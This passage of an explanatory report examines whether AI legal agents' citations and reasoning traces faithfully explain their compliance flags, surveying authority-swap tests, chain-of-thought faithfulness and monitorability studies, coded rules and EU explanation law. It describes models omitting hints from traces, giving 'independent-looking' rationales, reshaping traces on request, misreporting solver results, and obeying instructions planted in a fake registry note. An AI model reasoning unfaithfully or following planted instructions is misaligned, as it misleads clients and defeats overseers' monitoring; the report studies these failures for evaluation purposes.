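At *p* = 0.75, this is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. The next table compares this benchmark with the share of verdicts that changed in the fair cases. The benchmark is calculated from each model's published accuracy on the original authority. All figures are percentages.

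| | ECHR, changed | ECHR, benchmark | SCOTUS, changed | SCOTUS, benchmark | ContractNLI, changed | ContractNLI, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1 | 80.3 | 33.3 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 71.5 | 36.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 57.2 | 51.7 | 86.8 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4 | 50.1 | 46.7 | 60.9 | 63.6 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 64.3 |
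| Legal-Δ-14B | – | – | – | – | 66.7 | 64.3 |

On the ContractNLI contracts, the rates of 50.0% to 66.7% are about what to expect from a model that consults the obligation but sometimes makes mistakes, so they are no reason to think the models ignored it. They are only weak evidence that the models did consult it, because each rate comes from just 10 to 12 documents and could easily shift by 25 points by chance.

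The results look worse for the court cases. All ten ECHR and SCOTUS results are below their benchmarks, six of them by more than chance would usually explain in a sample of about 30 cases. The benchmarks are also uncertain, because the accuracy figures behind them come from about 30 cases each.

The benchmark assumes that a model is as accurate on the substituted authority as on the original, and as accurate on these cases as on the full sample. This cannot be true for some models. If Qwen3-8B were right 83.3% of the time on each SCOTUS question, it would get at least one wrong in at most 33.4% of the pairs. It would therefore get both right, and change its verdict, in at least 66.6% of the pairs. The observed rate was 33.3%, so its average accuracy on these pairs was at most about 67%, whether or not its errors were independent.

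In a fair case, then, every unchanged verdict is wrong under one of the two authorities. The rate of unchanged verdicts does not show whether the model ignored the authority or considered it and misapplied it. A model that favours one answer will also tend to keep its verdict. Llama-3-8B was right on 48.1% of the ECHR questions, no better than a coin toss, and kept the same verdict in nearly four-fifths of the fair cases, as it would if it mostly gave one answer regardless of the article.

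Both explanations are a problem for the client, but they require different repairs. Better instructions or examples may help if the model misapplies the law. But a model that never uses the law will keep citing it just as fluently after the law changes.

### What else could explain the results

Sadhu and colleagues tried two other changes to see how unstable the verdicts were in general. One of them, rewording the ECHR question without changing its meaning, altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 altered far more, 31.0% to 58.6%, so the models did respond to the article to some degree.

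Replacing the cited authority with a placeholder that has no legal standing changed 10.0% to 51.7% of ECHR verdicts and 26.7% to 43.3% of SCOTUS verdicts, often about as many as a real substitute did. For both Qwen models, the placeholder changed more ECHR verdicts than Article 3 did. Sadhu and colleagues read this as a sign that some of the changes are a general reaction to an altered prompt, and call the problem unresolved. But the placeholder is a poor measure of noise, because a careful model should find no violation of an article that doesn't exist. Half of the cases in the main sample were real violations of the original article, so a perfect model would change its verdict in about half of them.

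The low CaseHOLD figures are weak evidence about dependence on law, because only the name of the precedent changed. The surrounding text and the five holdings stayed the same, so a good lawyer would usually pick the same holding with the case name blacked out. The SCOTUS swap has a different weakness. An area of law is a subject heading, not a rule that a court applies, so a model that misclassifies an opinion has not necessarily disregarded a statute.

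With 30 cases per model in each main sample and one random seed, most differences between models are too small to support a ranking. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rate on SCOTUS (76.7%) but an ordinary one on ECHR (40.0%), and it was not in the fair-case test, so the effect of model size remains unclear. In a separate test, the document included a fake registry note with instructions to return a particular verdict, and five models followed them in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases.

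### Hints that reasoning models leave out

All seven models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering, might use the law more reliably and describe their reasons more accurately. Most of the evidence on whether they do concerns general knowledge and science, not law.

In the usual experiment, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning trace acknowledges it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young,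 2026).

Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family predicted it better than size. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. This matters for compliance flags because the client normally receives the final answer. Young reports that the exact rates depend on the marking method, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

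A contract can contain hints of this kind, such as a comment beside clause 9.2 that reads "legal has always accepted this". The agent may clear the clause because of the comment but cite only Article 33(2) as its reason. The client would then see a legal explanation for a decision based on office habit.

Such omissions may be more common when a legal agent receives documents through tool calls. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, for example on politics or ethics. They placed the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how an agent usually receives an email or a file. Among answers that followed the preference, they measured how often the reasoning trace recorded the decision to tailor the answer.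 This rate was lower for tool results on every model, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). It also fell on every model when the models had to infer the preference from raw documents instead of a summary.

Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The researchers inserted the tool results, so the models did not choose what to open, and the experiment involved preferences rather than legal rules. But an agent that reads contracts, comments and emails works under much the same conditions.

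*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint might lead a model to examine the suggested option more closely and find a sound argument for it, which the trace then describes accurately. The objection is fair, and it limits what the percentages above can show about reasoning in general. It helps a compliance officer less, because the colleague's comment is what the officer most needed to know about, and the trace leaves it out.

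### Contradictory questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) ran another test, which needs no hint. They asked 15 leading models of the time, and one model without the usual later training, pairs of questions whose correct answers must differ, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". The design is similar to that of the fair cases in the legal experiment.

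The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly about the hemispheres and answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable to a reader who hasn't seen the other. The model answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second.

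Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model contradicted itself often and in line with a wider lean towards yes or no. In the 2026 version of the paper, the share of 4,834 pairs that were unfaithful was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They acknowledge that reversing a question may change which facts the model recalls, so some contradictions may not be rationalisations.

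Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did almost perfectly here, although it acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in the other experiment. A trace can be consistent across questions and still leave out something that influenced the answer, so a supplier who cites one good faithfulness score has tested for only one kind of failure.

A tester can easily adapt the reversed question by asking an agent whether clause 9.2 complies with Article 33(2) and, in a fresh session, whether it breaches that article. If the agent answers yes to both and supports each answer with a plausible reading of "without undue delay", neither explanation deserves much trust. Consistent answers are weaker evidence in favor of trusting the explanations, because a model that ignores the article can also be consistent.

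### When the trace carries the reasoning

Whether a trace is informative seems to depend on whether the model needs it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, had already settled internally with what their traces revealed. They used three methods at successive points in each trace:

- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, predicted the final answer.
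- The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once.
- A second model read the trace so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, long before a reader of the trace could. The model kept writing apparent deliberation after its answer was largely fixed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance. For DeepSeek-R1 they then improved together, so the trace tracked the model's internal state. The gap between methods was larger for GPT-OSS, but still smaller than on MMLU. Traces backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe found large shifts in the predicted answer.

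Smaller models show the mismatch as well. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that, across nine open-weight models, internal commitment and the stated answer often did not match, usually because the model kept reasoning after it had committed. The two matched in 61.9% of steps, as cited by Sadhu and colleagues.

A model that commits to a verdict early may still have based it on the cited law. If Article 33(2) is in the input, the model processes it before writing any reasoning, and the article may determine the verdict at that point. Early commitment shows only that the written reasoning did not produce the verdict.

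There is also evidence that reasoning traces can be informative. A model that cannot solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps has to put something useful in them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model tested helped a second model predict how the first would answer a related question.

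For legal flags, this suggests that traces are least informative on familiar questions. Most models can recall that a processor must notify "without undue delay", so a page of reasoning about clause 9.2 may have little effect on the flag. A trace should be more informative when the agent has to combine a definition in one schedule with an exception in another and a statute that has changed since the contract was signed. None of these studies tested this prediction on legal work.

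### The newest models

The leading models of late 2026 can do more without writing out their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can complete many more tasks without a reasoning trace than earlier models could. Its traces are also shorter and more often almost empty. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can infer the model's behaviour from its trace, compared with previous models.

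Most of this decline disappears when the traces are longer, but it persists in some tests. In one test on health questions and another on destructive actions, OpenAI introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers. The trace often gave what the company calls an "independent-looking rationale", which made the effect of the change hard to detect. A compliance flag has the same problem if it cites Article 33(2) when a colleague's comment decided the verdict. On the health questions, Astra's traces were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its final answers mentioned the influence more often.

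Astra can also shape its trace on request. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a prompt told it not to reason about a history question, its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still gave the correct answer. Ordinary legal prompts contain no such instruction, so these results don't show that it routinely does so in legal work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, notes a similar ability and treats it as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

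A buyer cannot yet compare suppliers on this point. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. They looked for tests of three failures:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Hints can reveal this.
- The model needs to write the trace in order to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation. Altering or deleting steps can reveal this.
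- The model encodes information in its choice of words. Paraphrasing the trace can reveal this, because performance should then fall.

None of the three companies reports a full set of such tests, and those that report some use different methods. OpenAI found no sign of the hidden encoding in Astra. Developers also have reason to withhold raw traces, since competitors could train on them. A law firm may therefore have no trace to examine or store.

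### Looking inside the model for a single flag

Interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal computation instead of relying on its trace, are so far more useful for studying many answers than for explaining one. When Sadhu and colleagues rescored the same 30 ECHR responses with and without their correction for common words, the overall rate at which the model named the article again stayed at 53.3%, but the sentence at which the model appeared to commit changed in 8 of the 30. An auditor who relied on that reading to explain one flag could report a different moment of decision depending on a software setting.

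Interpretability tools have not clearly solved this problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) checked explanations of a model's behaviour against experiments that changed the input. Interpretability tools gave no improvement over just reading the transcript, and the result was the same for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) aims to assess single traces by comparing the displayed reasoning with evidence from the model's internal computation. Such methods require access to the model's internals, which customers of hosted commercial models do not have.

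Probes have a narrower use. Boppana and colleagues could tell when a model had settled on one of four options, but only after training the probe on many responses with known final answers. Simple linear probes performed near chance, and only a design that combined information from many tokens worked. Even a good probe can show only what the model is about to answer, not whether Article 33(2) is the reason. To show that it is, a researcher would have to alter the model's internal representation of the article partway through its reasoning and see whether the verdict changed. Sadhu and colleagues proposed this experiment but did not run it.

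*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains why reading a trace cannot replace such an experiment. A faithful trace must determine the answer, include everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and actually be used by the model. Testing the last condition requires changing the trace and observing the result, so no transcript alone can establish it.

For a single flag, changing the legal question takes less work than examining the model's internals, and a supplier can do it with any model. The supplier can ask the agent whether clause 9.2 breaches Article 33(2), and then whether it breaches Article 34(1), which does not bind the supplier. The verdict should change from "possible breach" to "no breach". An agent that reacts only to the words "ten business days" will probably flag both. The supplier can also reword the original question to see how much the verdict varies when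 the cited law stays the same.

The supplier should test a larger set of clauses and report how often the agent got both questions right, as well as how often its verdict changed, because the verdict also changes when both answers are wrong. A good score would show that the verdict depends on which article the question names, but the agent could still be relying on its memory rather than the retrieved text.

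## Compliance rules written as code

The authority-swap tests showed that a model can keep its verdict when the cited law changes. Making the rule part of the computation is one way to prevent this. A language model translates the regulation into a program. For each document, a model then extracts the facts the program needs, and the program works out the verdict and attaches the article number stored with each condition.

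### From provision to program

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, built such a system and illustrate the need for it with a South Korean case. An agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020, but published the details of this outsourcing only on 20 October 2021. Article 26(2) of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) requires that people be able to look up such details at any time. A language model classified the agency as compliant because it had published the details, but did not account for the sixteen months before publication.

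Code-as-Auditor handles such a case in four steps:

1. GPT-5 translates each provision into code that states when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how it affects other provisions, for example by creating an exception.
2. A verifier, also a language model, scores the code on criteria such as logical completeness and valid syntax, then returns it for correction. After up to ten rounds, the system keeps the version with the highest score.
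3. The code depends on a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For each case, the system splits these into questions about who, what, when and where, a scheme taken from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers true, false or none, where "none" means that the case contains no evidence either way.
4. The program runs on the answers and reports a violation if a provision applies and its compliance condition fails.

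In the Korean case, the third step checks whether the agency had disclosed the details in June 2020. It had not, so the program reports a violation of Article 26(2).

Kim and colleagues tested the system on existing benchmarks for the EU AI Act and the GDPR, and on 406 published decisions of the Korean data-protection authority. They compared it with direct prompting and with four methods that also convert rules into a formal representation, two as short tuples (such as who must do what) and two as logical formulas. Every method used Qwen2.5-7B to assess the cases. The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, for identifying the violated articles.

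| | EU AI Act | GDPR | PIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| Best of the four other formal methods | 87.6 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

Code-as-Auditor improved on direct prompting in the Korean cases by raising fewer false alarms. It found 80.0% of the violations, while direct prompting found 87.5%. But their F1 scores imply that only about 18% of direct prompting's flags were correct, compared with about 42% of Code-as-Auditor's, which means more than half of Code-as-Auditor's flags were still wrong.

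Code-as-Auditor has less of an advantage over stronger models. On two further tasks, about US telemarketing rules and federal tax law, it scored 92.0% and 82.7%, while the best models without coded rules scored 90.7% (GPT-5) and 81.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Differences this small could be due to variation between runs. Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 44.6% and 40.3%, so the main benefit was that a small model could match a large one by using code the large one had written.

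The verifier's score is a poor guide to whether the code is right. When the researchers allowed 14 rounds of correction instead of ten, F1 fell by 12.7 points on the GDPR and 16.3 on PIPA. The verdicts got worse even though the system always keeps the highest-scoring version, so extra rounds should not lower the verifier's score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the loop does not establish that the code preserves the statute's meaning. The Korean cases were also easier to read than a real file, because GPT-5 had summarized each decision's central legal points.

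### Fixed rules for combining a model's answers

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the law in its original wording and turns only the last step into code. The model reads the GDPR provisions beside a description of the case and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each. Fixed rules then combine the answers across four levels, each overriding those below it: the scope of the law, special situations such as health data, ordinary provisions, and general principles. For the AI Act, the model answers ten multiple-choice questions based on an online compliance checker, and the program follows the answers through a decision graph.

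This worked well for the AI Act, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 71% to 88% and GPT-5's from 75% to 86%. On the GDPR, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy hardly changed, GPT-5's fell from 88% to 82%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 90% to 81%. A program that answered "prohibited" every time would have scored 76%.

One reason for the losses is that reasoning models are more often unsure, and ContextLens returns "prohibited" when it finds no clear permission. In one case, Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and informed its users, which the benchmark labels as permitted. Gemini 2.5 Flash found no consent and no legal obligation, and was unsure whether a contract made the processing necessary. ContextLens then reported a violation of Article 6(1)(a), the provision on consent. But Article 6(1) requires only one of several legal bases, so a lack of consent is not a breach in itself. The verdict came from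 a default for missing information, which the citation did not show. Li and colleagues add that the benchmark's label may be wrong, but even then the citation would misstate the reason for the verdict.

Code-as-Auditor does the opposite by default and treats an unproven condition as no violation. The two systems could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same document if it omits a relevant fact. Such gaps are common. Li and colleagues examined the uncertainty of three models, and each model found at least one unresolved factor in over 98% of the cases.

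The priority rules also contain legal opinions. ContextLens lets Article 9, on sensitive data, override Article 6, although some scholars argue that processing such data must satisfy both. Its list of GDPR articles also omits Article 33, so it could not flag clause 9.2 on the right ground, however well the model analysed the contract.

### Clause 9.2 as a coded rule

A program for Article 33(2) could be as short as this:

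```
applies  = supplier_is_processor and clause_covers_breach_notice
complies = clock_starts_at_awareness and notice_hours <= LIMIT
flag     = applies and not complies      # Article 33(2)
```

For clause 9.2, the first three facts are true and `notice_hours` is 336, or two weeks. The condition about the clock follows the wording of Article 33(2). It would also catch the clause discussed earlier that lets the supplier finish a risk assessment first.

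Code-as-Auditor succeeded on a similar point in another Korean case. An organisation had notified people soon after its investigation ended, but the police had reported the breach four months earlier. The law required notice "without delay", and the program counted from the police report. Four months is a delay on any reading, so the program didn't need an exact time limit as long as it counted from the right date.

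Clause 9.2 has the right starting point, so the verdict depends on `LIMIT`. Article 33(2) gives no number for it, so someone has to choose one. A programmer might borrow the controller's 72 hours from Article 33(1), or a company might take 48 hours from its playbook. The EDPB accepts a fixed period in the contract, so the company may set a limit, but the number is its own policy.

Clause 9.2 fails under both limits, but a clause that allowed 72 hours would pass under the first and fail under the second. The program would cite Article 33(2) for both results. The number is the real reason for the flag, so an accurate explanation would include it: "exceeds our 48-hour limit, which the privacy team set to apply Article 33(2)".

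A contract without a number causes a different problem. Clause 9.2 of the European Commission's standard clauses for controllers and processors, published on EUR-Lex, covers the same duty but requires notice "without undue delay" and gives no period, so `notice_hours` is empty and the program cannot make the comparison. If the program treats a missing number as a violation, it will flag the Commission's own wording, but if it treats one as compliance, it will pass a clause that promises notice "in due course" after the supplier becomes aware.

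### What a contract strictly implies

A logic solver makes this need for an added assumption explicit. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver called Z3, which checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A contract clause *P* entails a conclusion *H* if *P* and "not *H*" cannot both be true, and contradicts it if *P* and *H* cannot both be true. Otherwise the result is neutral. Article 33(2) and clause 9.2 together are neutral on whether the clause allows undue delay until someone adds the premise that ten business days is too long.

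To find out how often this happens, the researchers relabelled examples from ContractNLI, the collection of non-disclosure agreements used in the authority-swap tests. Under the stricter test, they changed 71 labels from entailment to neutral, about a third of the roughly 210 original entailments implied by the published totals. The share is approximate because the paper reports 400 relabelled examples, but its totals add up to 500.

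In one example, an agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". A lawyer would readily conclude that this includes spoken information, but the strict label is neutral because the text does not state that speech is a form of disclosure. Reasonable people can disagree about such cases, and the two annotators labelled 19% of the examples differently, mostly over whether a conclusion was entailed or neutral.

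Wang and colleagues then compared three ways of reaching a label. The model judged the text directly, reasoned over its own translation of the text into logic, or had Z3 run that translation. The figures are percentages, and always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%.

| | Direct judgment | Model reasons over its translation | Z3 runs the translation | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
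| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Z3 scored lower than the model's own reasoning every time, partly because code that still failed after three repair attempts counted as wrong. But Claude's code always ran eventually, and Z3 still scored 8.5 points lower than Claude's own reasoning. A solver has to follow a translation even if it is faulty, while a model can disregard the error and answer from the original text.

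That freedom makes the model's formal reasoning a poor explanation. The models had instructions to run the solver, but they often reported an entailment or contradiction when running the code gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate fell to 28.6% when they left out invalid code. A client who receives logical formulas with a verdict should therefore ask whether a program or the model produced the verdict.

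Running the solver does not help if the translation contains invented premises, because Z3 would treat them as facts. One contract required the parties to return materials on request, and the model's translation added permissions and duties that survive the end of the contract, neither of which was in the text.

Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would turn a neutral result into a definite one, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For clause 9.2, the lawyer would decide whether ten business days is an undue delay. Wang and colleagues have not tested this, but it would make a named person responsible for the decision, and the solver would then work out what follows from it.

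### Which parts of the explanation are faithful

Once the code and the facts are fixed, the program applies the rule faithfully by construction. Memorized answers and comments in the margin cannot affect the result. For example, if someone changes `notice_hours` from 336 to 24 under a 48-hour limit, the flag on clause 9.2 must disappear, and one run can confirm this.

This guarantee does not extend to the citation. In the short program above, "Article 33(2)" is a comment, and changing it to "Article 20" would not change any verdict. The article influenced the flag only if the model used its text when writing the conditions. A model trained on the GDPR could have generated them from its training and added the article number afterwards, which would be post-rationalisation at an earlier stage. A tester can investigate this by altering the article's text, having the model write the code again,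 and checking whether the conditions change.

A lawyer can review the translation once and then use it for all four hundred supplier contracts, although a mistake in it would also affect all four hundred. The model has to extract the facts again for each contract. If a rule needs five facts and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right in only 77% of contracts (0.95⁵). The wording of the questions also matters. When Kim and colleagues removed the step that adapts the checklist to each case, recall on the Korean cases fell by 38 points, although the coded law stayed the same.

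A client can easily find extraction errors if the flag shows each fact beside the sentence it came from. Anyone can compare "336 hours" with "within ten business days" without knowing the GDPR. The client still needs a lawyer to judge whether 48 hours is the right limit.

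## What EU law requires to be explained and logged

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which comes close to legally requiring a faithful explanation. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds another right to an explanation and duties to keep logs. These rules mainly protect individuals, so they rarely apply to a flag on a contract between companies, such as the one on clause 9.2.

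### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, citing trade secrecy, but an Austrian court ruled against it in 2019. The company had told CK her score and that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", which the court found insufficient. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it considered the explanation adequate, although the company had added nothing to it. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court had to decide what else Dun & Bradstreet must tell her.

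That court suspected that the explanation was false as well as thin. The information CK received showed that she had very good credit, but the actual assessment had led to a refusal. The court appointed an expert, who proposed that the company disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
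- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

### What the explanation must contain

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

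The Court of Justice connected the two articles by reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore entitles them to a real explanation of how the system works and of the result it produced. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of their personal data the system used. A controller cannot avoid this duty by pointing out that its system is complex.

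The Court held that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough to answer the request, because few people could understand either. Suppose a lender requires 60 points. It gives every applicant 20 points, plus two for each year at their current address and one for each €100 of monthly income. An applicant with three years at her address and an income of €2,000 scores 20 + 6 + 20 = 46. Even with a formula this simple, she could not tell how the lender reached her score without knowing which values it entered, and a real formula may have dozens of factors.

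The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a different kind of explanation, one that shows how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. In the example, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have passed with an income of €3,400 or ten years at her address. If she has lived there for twelve years, she can see that the lender has the wrong data and that the correct figure would have given her 64 points.

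Such an explanation describes a counterfactual test in plain words and is only as reliable as that test. The lender has to run the system again with the changed data. If it instead asks a language model what would have changed the outcome, the model may give a plausible answer that a rerun would not confirm. The test also changes only the applicant's data, not the law, so it cannot show whether a cited statute affected the outcome.

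The judgment does not list mandatory items as the expert did. It bases a person's right to check that their data are correct on the opening words of Article 15(1), not on point (h), which covers the explanation. On the mismatch in CK's case, the Court held that if the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company had to explain how it had reached the real one.

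### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secret relieved it of any duty to tell CK more. Austrian law supported this position because it generally excluded access to personal data where access would compromise a business or trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

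A lender that makes automated decisions with a supplier's model must itself explain those decisions, even if the supplier keeps its prompts and scoring rules secret. The lender should secure access to them in the purchase contract, at least for a regulator or court, because otherwise it may have nothing to hand over.

### Could a citation added afterwards meet the test?

The Court did not consider language models or legal citations, so the answer below is an argument based on the ruling's wording, not part of the ruling itself.

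Suppose a bank's AI legal agent reads a loan application and warns that granting the loan would breach a rule against unaffordable lending. The bank automatically refuses the loan and cites the rule in its letter. But the model flagged the application because it resembled others that the model associates with default, and it found the rule afterwards, so the citation is correct but post-rationalised.

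The letter would probably fail even if the citation were faithful, because an article number does not show which of the applicant's data the system used. The post-rationalisation is a further defect, because the letter presents the rule as the reason for the refusal although the system reached the result in another way. The Court's answer on CK's mismatched assessments tends to support this view.

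The bank could reply that "procedure and principles" refers to how its system works in general, not to the cause of each verdict. This argument has some merit, since the Court asked for a simple account, not a trace of the model's internal computation. A bank could accurately write that a model assesses income and payment history and that a separate search then finds the relevant rule. The citation would still be post-rationalised, but the letter would no longer misdescribe it, because it would offer the rule as a legal justification and explain the decision separately. But a general description would not be enough on its own, because the right also covers the result in the person's own case.

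A more serious difficulty is that the bank may not know what its model did. The tests on hints and changed authorities showed that neither the citation nor the model's written reasoning reliably reveals this. The model's complexity does not excuse the bank, so the bank carries the risk. It can reduce that risk by rerunning applications with changed data or by using coded rules for the final decision.

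### Specific reasons under US credit law

US lenders have long faced a similar requirement. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not see its relevance.

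A letter that only cited a lending statute would fail in the United States too, because it would name no factor. The American duty is broader than Article 22 in one respect, since it also covers decisions made by people, but it requires less detail. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that three years was too short or that ten would have been enough.

### A second right to an explanation

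Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if the decision was not fully automated. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

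"High-risk" is a legal category, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses that matter here. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises the annex as covering areas such as employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and justice. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 86 binds the deployer. It applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence where both would apply.

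The wording of Article 86 is less helpful than "actually applied" to someone who doubts a citation. A bank could describe the system's role as "it warned of a possible breach, and a member of staff reviewed the warning" and list the cited rule as a main element of the decision. It is unsettled whether the bank must also disclose that the model found the rule afterwards.

### When the duties apply

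The EU has postponed many of the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include legal and credit tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

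| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, in principle |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
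| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. An applicant who wants an explanation of an automated refusal before December 2027 therefore has a much safer claim under the GDPR.

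The European Union kept an exemption for high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, which lasts until their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before those dates, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A credit tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the logging duties. The exemption may help suppliers of language-model tools less, because they often replace the underlying model, but the amendment leaves unclear whether such a replacement is a significant change in design.

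### What Article 12 leaves open

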